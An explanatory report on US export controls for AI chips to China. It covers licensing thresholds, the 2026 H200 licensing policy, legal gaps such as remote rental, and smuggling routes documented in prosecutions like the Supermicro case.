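# How restricted AI chips reach China: smuggling compared with legal gaps in US export controls

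## What do the US controls on AI chips restrict?

US export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced these rules in October 2022 and has changed them several times since. Chinese companies have still obtained restricted chips, some through smuggling, which breaks the rules, and others through legal gaps. Legal gaps have also let them use chips installed in other countries. Since December 2025, BIS has also approved some sales to China.

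### AI chips and the route to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of this arithmetic. The Californian company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and the later H200. Its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is newer and faster.

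AI chips run inside servers. A typical AI server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, cooling and fast links that let the chips run one job together. Companies that train large models connect thousands of these servers in a data centre.

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Other companies supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors and resellers. A data-centre operator installs the servers and either uses them or rents out their computing power over a network. A chip may change hands several times, in several countries, before it is used, and Nvidia may never deal with the final user.

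### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that determine whether a shipment needs a licence, based on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Their current legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS lists controlled items by code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090 and computers containing them are 4A090, so a chip is still controlled when it is mounted in a server. BIS also groups countries, and China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Some controls depend on the buyer. Companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. Other controls depend on the purpose, such as military use or building a supercomputer in China.

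BIS decides each licence application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. From the start, the policy for China was a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban for sellers of AI chips.

The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changing the item's user or use within a foreign country). A trader in Singapore therefore needs a US licence to send a controlled server on to Shenzhen, even though the trader and the server are both outside the United States.

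US law also covers chips made abroad, such as in Taiwan, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines, and chip designers depend on American software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

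Renting is harder to fit into this scheme because a company in Shanghai that rents time on chips in Malaysia receives no chip. For years, the EAR did not plainly require a licence for the rental itself. BIS did not act against this practice until November 2026, as Dille reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. The rule created the item codes for AI chips and the computers that contain them, restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, and placed separate controls on chip-making equipment. When it revised these controls a year later, BIS (2023) said that advanced chips and supercomputers help to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks to use AI models trained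 on such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

To decide which chips count as advanced, the rules use a measure of computing speed called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes the 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers normally count both when they quote a chip's speed, so the formula reduces to trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's score merely by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

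The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, but these apply only when many of the numbers are zero, and the rules don't count them. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's earlier A100, at just under 5,000, is just above the threshold.

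The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. The 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, dropped the link-speed test. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not replace one large restricted chip with several small ones.

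In the same revision, BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, mostly with a presumption of approval. It also applied the requirement to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is registered. Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list, so a seller could still ship H100s there without a licence if the buyer was not covered by the headquarters rule and the seller did not know that the chips would go on to a prohibited user or destination.

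Companies complained about the complexity of the 2022 rule. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculations and published five new "red flags", signs that should make a seller suspicious of an order. The complaint has some force, because the system relies on thousands of sellers and resellers to judge who their customers are, and many of them are not export lawyers.

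In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and limited how many most countries could buy. BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so the 2023 country list remained in effect.

### Adding up different chips

Because chips differ widely in computing power, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents to estimate how much computing power has reached China. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The simplest conversion divides a chip's TPP by the H100's. A B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, then counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents, and a server with eight B200s counts as about 18.

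Converting chips to H100-equivalents by TPP is crude because it leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though its faster and larger memory makes it noticeably better at running large models. H100-equivalents are useful for comparing large totals but are a poor guide to what a particular data centre can do.

### The licensing policy of January 2026

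By 2025 the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could lawfully buy was the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip designed to fall below the thresholds. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December President Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

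The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. For certain chips the rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). It must pass both tests. The makers' published specifications give these approximate values:

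| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100-equivalents | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 1 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 | No |

The H200 is well under both limits, while AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit. BIS names both chips as examples of what the policy covers. The B200 exceeds both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

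Passing the technical tests only earns a seller a case-by-case review. The seller must also certify or document the following:

- The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and no party on the Entity List is involved in the deal or will get remote access.
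- The Chinese recipient has procedures for screening its customers and physical security at its site.
- BIS has a list of any intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places.
- An independent American laboratory will check the chips before they leave the United States.

The rule's introduction describes the cap as a share of units shipped, while the binding text counts aggregate TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model. The cap is higher than it may look because the US total includes all past shipments to US customers, from the product's first shipment until the date of the application. By January 2026, the H200 had been on sale for more than a year. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cited an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number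 of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

Recipients that rent out computing power also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to a user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch.

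The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Licence applications to ship H200s directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, where they pass through the laboratory and, as Tang and Tran explained, incur a 25% tariff. Case-by-case review also covers only users located in China or Macau, and a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere still faces a presumption of denial. On paper, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Johor, Malaysia.

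Verification is the weak point. BIS says it will routinely confirm that what sellers certify is accurate, by any method it thinks appropriate. But much of the information about users comes from the Chinese recipient, and Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could audit it once the chips were in China, where recipients can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits. The laboratory test doesn't help verify users, because it only establishes what the chip is.

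### What BIS has approved and what has arrived

US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his statutory powers to publish the licensing records for AI chip exports to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000.

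The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The January rule excludes parties on the Entity List and military users as the EAR define them, but it does not exclude companies just for being on the Pentagon's list.

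Most of these chips had not been shipped, though McGuire also spoke of them as if they had been. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

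By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips and has withheld approval for large imports to the mainland. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under US law those chips have already been exported to China.

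The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed. The evidence for chips in use on the mainland is firmer and points to a much smaller number. Several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, which suggests tens of thousands in all.

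Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecasts included none. She gave no reason.

### Smuggling, legal gaps and licensed sales

Restricted chips and their computing power reach Chinese users through smuggling, legal gaps and licensed sales. Smuggling means moving a controlled chip to a forbidden destination or user without the required licence, usually by deceiving a seller or an official. A legal gap lets users obtain restricted chips, their parts or their computing power without breaking the rules in force at the time. A licensed sale has the US government's approval, so it is neither smuggling nor a legal gap.

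Whether a chip falls under licensed sales, legal gaps or smuggling depends on the transaction and its date, and the same chip can move from one category to another. A licensed sale of an H200 becomes smuggling if the approved buyer in China hands the chip to a military laboratory without permission. A rental contract that used a legal gap in October 2026 may need a licence in December.

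## When is getting a restricted chip or its computing power illegal?

BIS's *Part 736*, which lists the EAR's ten general prohibitions, allows traders to proceed without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. To show that someone got a chip illegally, the government therefore has to identify a specific act that required a licence but did not have one, or a related offence such as lying on an export form.

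### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The licence rules apply to three acts, and BIS's *Part 734* contains the definitions:

- An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. A chip in a suitcase counts as much as a container of servers.
- A reexport is an actual shipment from one foreign country to another of an item that the EAR cover.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The chip need not leave the building.

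A shipment that passes through other countries counts as an export to its final destination. A server that leaves California for Penang, with onward transport to Shenzhen already arranged, is an export to China even if the first waybill lists only Malaysia. If a Malaysian company instead buys the server, runs it for a year and then sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, the sale is a separate reexport. The Malaysian company needs the licence for that sale even if Malaysian law allows it, because complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from the EAR.

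Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as the destination. Under the 2023 headquarters test, a Beijing firm's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence for H100s even if they stay outside China. As first written, the test applied if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*.

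### Knowledge and red flags

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. Under BIS's *Part 772*, a person knows something if they are certain or nearly certain of it, or if they are aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning others. A seller who tells a customer "don't tell me where these are going" may well meet this definition.

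The definition doesn't specify a percentage for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a lower and clearer bar. It would have replaced the phrase with "more likely than not", added a "reasonable person" standard and given exporters a safe harbour. The current definition keeps the old wording, so it is still arguable whether a seller who thought diversion was, say, 60% likely had "knowledge" of it.

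BIS has begun to rely on the full definition of knowledge. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, described a July 2025 case in which a seller of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China that combined a guilty plea with a BIS settlement. The settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, not just on what it actually knew.

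Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller who sees nothing odd about an order may rely on what the customer says without investigating further. If there is a red flag, the seller must look into the end use, the end user and the final destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise the seller should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A company also may not tell its sales staff to avoid discussing these matters, and one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

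The general list of red flags has more than two dozen entries. They include a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS added 11 more for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), including these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
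- The customer's address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Many honest customers fit the first description, since a large share of the companies now building AI data centres did not buy such chips before 2022. A data centre without enough power to run its own servers is much harder to explain. BIS also suggests site visits or independent audits, and closer scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power several thousand H100s. These are recommendations, but a seller who skips them after seeing a red flag will find it harder to deny knowledge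 later.

### Civil violations and crimes

The Export Control Reform Act sets civil and criminal penalties in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. The civil clause requires no intent, so a company that ships a B200 to Shenzhen because a clerk misread the item code has still violated the EAR. But some of the underlying prohibitions do require knowledge. General Prohibition Five, for example, forbids "knowingly" sending goods to a prohibited end user or end use, while General Prohibition One, which covers sending controlled goods to a country for which they need a licence, does not include that word.

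Violating export controls is a crime only if the violation is wilful. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, so ignoring warning signs can lead to a civil penalty without being enough for a conviction.

Prosecutors can add charges from other statutes, and they often bring several together. The main ones are:

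| Charge | State of mind required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil violation of the EAR | None in general; knowledge for some prohibitions | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Crime under the Export Control Reform Act | Wilfulness | $1 million per violation and, for a person, 20 years in prison |
| Smuggling goods from the United States | Knowing or fraudulent conduct | 10 years in prison |
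| Conspiracy under the general federal statute | Agreement to commit an offence or defraud the government | 5 years in prison |
| False export filing | Knowledge that the filing is false | 5 years in prison |

The civil figure comes from BIS's *Penalties* and dates from January 2025. BIS normally raises it each year for inflation, but OMB, the White House budget office, canceled this year's increase in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) because a lapse in government funding meant there was no consumer price figure for October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) notes that the cancellation covers export control penalties.

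For AI servers, the civil penalty depends far more on the transaction value than on the fixed amount. A company that illegally exports $50 million of servers in one transaction faces a civil penalty of up to $100 million, while the criminal fine is $1 million. Anyone convicted also forfeits the goods, the gross proceeds and any property used in the crime. BIS can also issue a denial order, which could put a distributor of American servers out of business because it bars the company from taking part in any transaction covered by the EAR and bars others from exporting with it.

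False filings are useful to prosecutors because the evidence is a document. Exporters report shipments in the government's Automated Export System, where the code NLR certifies that no licence is required. If an exporter enters NLR and names a Malaysian user for a B200 server that it knows is bound for Shenzhen, the filing itself is an offence. The EAR separately ban misrepresentation in BIS's *Part 764*, which covers lies that reach the government "indirectly through any other person". A buyer who deceives a seller is therefore responsible when the seller innocently repeats the lie in an export filing.

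The smuggling statute applies to goods leaving the United States and to people who knowingly buy, hide or transport them before they leave. It does not cover a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the United States, so prosecutors would have to rely on the Export Control Reform Act. Conspiracy charges apply to organisers who never touched a chip, even if customs officers stop the shipment. The Export Control Reform Act has its own conspiracy offence, with the same 20-year maximum sentence as the completed crime.

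### Dealing in chips that someone else has smuggled

People who handle a smuggled chip after it arrives can also break the law. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, finance, transport or service an item covered by the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS also lists this conduct as a violation in Part 764.

This prohibition can reach a bank that lends against smuggled servers, a data centre that houses them and an engineer who repairs them. Each must know of the violation, but knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. BIS treats a request to service equipment with a doubtful licence history as a red flag, for example if the owner would almost certainly have been refused a licence. A server maker that sold a B200 machine to a company in Thailand and then gets a support request for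 it from Shenzhen has to ask how it got there.

### Six invented cases

A front company buys in its own name to hide the real user or destination. Suppose a front company in Malaysia orders 50 B200 servers from a Californian manufacturer in October 2026, declares that they are for its own data centre, and sends them on to Shenzhen. This is smuggling. The front company has moved the servers to China without a licence, lied about the end user, and acted with intent to evade the EAR, which is itself a violation. Because it did this knowingly, it has also committed a crime. The Chinese customer who arranged the scheme is liable for conspiracy and for causing the violation. The same order in December would also need a licence for the export to Malaysia, because the November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for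 qualifying companies with US headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An honest distributor that sold to the front company has committed no crime if it checked the company's ownership, saw a working data centre with enough power, and found no red flags. Its civil liability is less clear. The goods were bound for China from the start, so on a literal reading the distributor exported them to China without a licence, and General Prohibition One does not require knowledge. Under BIS's guidance, a seller that finds no red flags may rely on the customer's word, but BIS also states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". A heavy penalty seems unlikely, because the Act allows BIS to weigh culpability and cooperation. BIS also counts voluntary disclosure in the distributor's favour. Once the distributor learns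 the truth, it must correct what it told the government and stop servicing the machines.

A less careful distributor takes the same order from a company that is two months old, with a law office as its address and no data centre that anyone can find. A salesman asks where the servers will go, and his manager tells him to stop asking. The distributor has knowledge as the EAR defines it, because the manager deliberately avoided the facts and the salesman's suspicions may count as the company's. It has violated General Prohibition Ten by selling goods while aware of a high probability that the buyer would divert them. Whether it has committed a crime depends on the evidence that it acted wilfully. Messages in which the manager helped the buyer invent an end user would probably be enough to prove that.

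The fourth case takes place entirely inside China. A start-up in Shenzhen buys two smuggled B200 servers from a local dealer and trains a model on them. The dealer has made an unlicensed in-country transfer, and the start-up has broken General Prohibition Ten if it knew the servers had been supplied illegally. The start-up would find it hard to claim ignorance, because BIS still reviews B200 licences for China under a presumption of denial. Its knowledge would be less clear if the servers held H200s, because BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar chips for Chinese customers.

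US officials can do little about the purchase, however. BIS can investigate abroad, but it promises to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and in practice it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect anything in Shenzhen. China has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not enforce US licence requirements. Whoever brought the servers past Chinese customs may have broken Chinese law, but a company that bought them from a domestic dealer may not have. The United States can still put the start-up on the Entity List, cut it off from American suppliers, or have its managers arrested if they travel to a country that will extradite them.

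In the fifth case, a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian owner bought the chips lawfully and keeps them. Before 19 November 2026, this was normally a legal gap, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But BIS warned in its 2025 guidance that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Some critics argue that the old rules covered more than that.

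Since 19 November, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, so a rental of 2,000 is well above the limit and a rental of 500 is below it. The rule applies to whoever supplies the chips, not directly to the company that rents them, although a customer that hides its Chinese parent could be liable for causing a violation. It also matters when the data centre got its chips, because the rule covers the movement or transfer of chips, and some parties have 90 days to comply with parts of it. A new cluster for the Chinese customer clearly needs a licence. It is less clear whether an existing cluster does, since a change of end user inside Malaysia can itself be an in-country transfer.

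Finally, suppose a company in Beijing hears that BIS will restrict a chip next Monday, orders 10,000 of them, and receives them by Friday. Nobody has broken any rule, because no licence was required on the day of shipment. The company's motive makes no difference, because the EAR's ban on evasion covers only provisions already in force. Chips shipped the following week would need a licence even if they were ordered before the rule took effect, unless BIS had made an exception for orders already on their way. If the company later sells some of its chips to another Chinese company, that sale is an in-country transfer subject to the new rule. BIS also requires a licence for a new software key that unlocks or renews the use of hardware, if the hardware itself has come to need a licence since it was first sold.

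### Three meanings of "loophole"

Politicians and journalists call nearly all of these practices loopholes. *Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025) lists cloud rental, chips designed to fall below the thresholds, smuggling and front companies among the ways Chinese companies get around the controls. Yuan notes that rental is legal and smuggling is not, but describes the remedies for all of them as closing loopholes. President Trump's trade order of January 2025, which Yuan quotes, told officials to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls", wording that doesn't specify what kind of problem they should look for.

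Some loopholes are oversights that regulators would have closed if they had foreseen them. The 2022 link-speed test, which Nvidia got around with slower links, is a plausible example.

In other cases officials left the gap on purpose. According to Yuan, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave three reasons for the original controls. One was to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips to China. On that view, the policy was meant to allow chips just under the threshold. Critics who think the threshold is too high disagree with the policy itself, so tighter drafting would not resolve their objection.

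The word can also mean a breach that nobody punishes. The headquarters test came close to this in 2025 and 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test to a different part of the EAR, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters were unsure whether the test had lapsed too. BIS confirmed a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had not. Companies that had shipped chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in the meantime may have broken a rule they believed was suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised companies to consider disclosing past violations. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not need to stop using the chips they had for the time being.

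Remote access is the most disputed example. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. "Circumventing" suggests wrongdoing, but BIS had itself told the industry that renting was outside the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, so it is hard to call the gap an oversight. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in Congress in April 2024, would have extended export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

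The remedy depends on these differences. If a practice already breaks the rules, the government needs investigators, end-use checks and prosecutions. Another prohibition adds little, because a front company that lied under the old rule can lie again under a new one. Investigators can't stop a lawful practice. An inspector who visited a Malaysian data centre in October 2026 and found a Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s would normally have had no violation to report. BIS or Congress had to change the law first, and where the gap was deliberate, they also had to decide that closing it was worth the lost sales.

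However, new rules can sometimes help with enforcement. BIS justified the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries by the risk of diversion. The requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, whereas previously they might have learned of the sale only after the servers had disappeared.

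## How are chips smuggled out of the supply chain?

Court filings describe much the same route across cases. A front company orders servers in its own name and signs a statement that it will use them. The seller ships them to a trading hub such as Singapore or Malaysia, where someone repacks them and sends them on to China. Diversion, the step that turns an apparently lawful sale into smuggling, usually happens at the hub, after the seller has been paid.

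Most of what the public knows about this route comes from prosecutors. Defendants who plead guilty admit the conduct, but no jury has yet ruled on the largest case, and two of the four people charged in it are fugitives.

### From the order to China

The fullest account of this kind of smuggling is the US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which concerns servers made by the Californian company Supermicro. Prosecutors say that two Supermicro managers worked with brokers who had customers in China. The managers allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.

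Front companies vary in how established they are. Prosecutors said in November 2025 that a group had bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never dealt in property. In the Los Angeles case of August 2025, the defendants' company opened soon after the first controls took effect in October 2022. Company-1, by contrast, bought billions of dollars of servers over about two years and had executives, warehouses and a long order history.

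The seller's own staff have the best chance of noticing a false buyer. BIS's list of red flags includes orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering lasers, and an estate agent ordering data-centre chips is a similar mismatch. But these checks work only if the seller wants to catch false buyers. The Florida defendants included the owner of an Alabama electronics business who had allegedly supplied the chips, and in the Supermicro case the alleged organisers worked for the seller.

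The next step is falsifying the paperwork. A manufacturer normally asks who will use a server and where, and its compliance team, which makes sure the company follows export law, decides whether to release the order. The Supermicro defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records and sent false messages to make Company-1 look like the end user. A compliance officer in California can look up a company's registration and ask for a data-centre contract, but much of the other evidence comes from the customer or the salespeople who brought in the order, and prosecutors say both were lying in this case.

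No government official had to approve the sale either, because the general licence requirement for hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore began only in November 2026. Officials received an export filing based on what the buyer had told the seller.

Delivery to the hub looks like ordinary trade. According to the US Department of Justice, workers often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Several other cases involve Singapore and Malaysia, which have large ports and many electronics traders. Malaysia also has many real data centres under construction, so shipments of AI servers are not unusual there.

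Freight companies handle the goods at this point and could notice when the named recipient is not a data centre. Prosecutors in Los Angeles counted at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. BIS treats a freight forwarder listed as the final destination as a red flag, but forwarders are paid to move goods and may know nothing about TPP or licence rules.

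The repacking happens in a warehouse. Company-1 allegedly used a logistics company to put the servers into unmarked boxes before they went to China. In the Texas case of December 2025, prosecutors said that workers in several American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of what investigators believed was an invented company, and that the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary electrical parts. Warehouse workers can see that this is odd, but they work for the people who ordered it, and commercial customers sometimes have honest reasons to ask for plain packaging.

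On the last leg, the goods go from the hub to China or Hong Kong. US law requires a licence for this reexport, but the hub's customs officers work for another government. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and Malaysia had no permit requirement of its own for American AI chips until July 2025. A false description on the customs form gives officers even less reason to open a box.

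Payments for smuggled chips often don't match the cover story. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors said that the defendants' company received payments from firms in Hong Kong and China, and none from the firms in Singapore and Malaysia that it listed as recipients. In a Texas case, prosecutors traced more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A seller's finance department and a bank can both see who paid an invoice, but unless someone sends the bank the shipping papers, it sees only a transfer between two electronics companies.

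### Why a large order raises few questions

Most large orders from Southeast Asia are probably honest, and a seller that suspected every new data-centre company would lose real customers. Intermediaries make it harder to tell which orders are honest. Nvidia sells to a server maker, which may sell to a distributor, which sells to a data-centre company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). In the Supermicro case, the chain was one link shorter. Nvidia supplied Supermicro, which supplied Company-1, which allegedly sent the servers to China.

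Sellers have less financial incentive to question buyers than the maximum penalties suggest. Suppose a server maker earns 10%, or $5 million, on a $50 million order, and the maximum civil penalty is $100 million. A company that cared only about money would refuse the order if it saw more than a 5% chance of paying the full penalty. But BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, and a case can take years to build, so a firm could easily persuade itself that the risk was lower than 5%.

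Salespeople have an even stronger incentive than the company to sell to a doubtful customer, because they earn the commission now, while any fine comes later and falls mainly on the company. Their interests can also conflict with the company's when AI chips are scarce. A manufacturer that rejects a doubtful customer can then usually sell the same servers to someone else and lose little, but the salesperson who brought in that customer loses the sale.

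Managers can protect a compliance team from this pressure, but one of the accused in the Supermicro case, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. An employee who doubted one of his customers would have been questioning a founder.

### The Supermicro case

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. It charged Liaw, an American citizen, together with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a broker and "fixer". Each faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and two lesser conspiracy counts.

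The servers contained H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026). BIS's later approvals of H200 sales to Chinese companies do not legalise earlier unlicensed shipments.

According to the March release, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports commonly give the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, but prosecutors have not publicly accounted for every server in that total. The $510 million is a minimum for a few weeks. Prosecutors also wrote of "massive quantities" overall, so the full amount may be far larger.

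Those weeks came just before companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule and its wider licence requirements. That deadline could have been a reason to rush servers out of the United States, but the release doesn't explain the timing.

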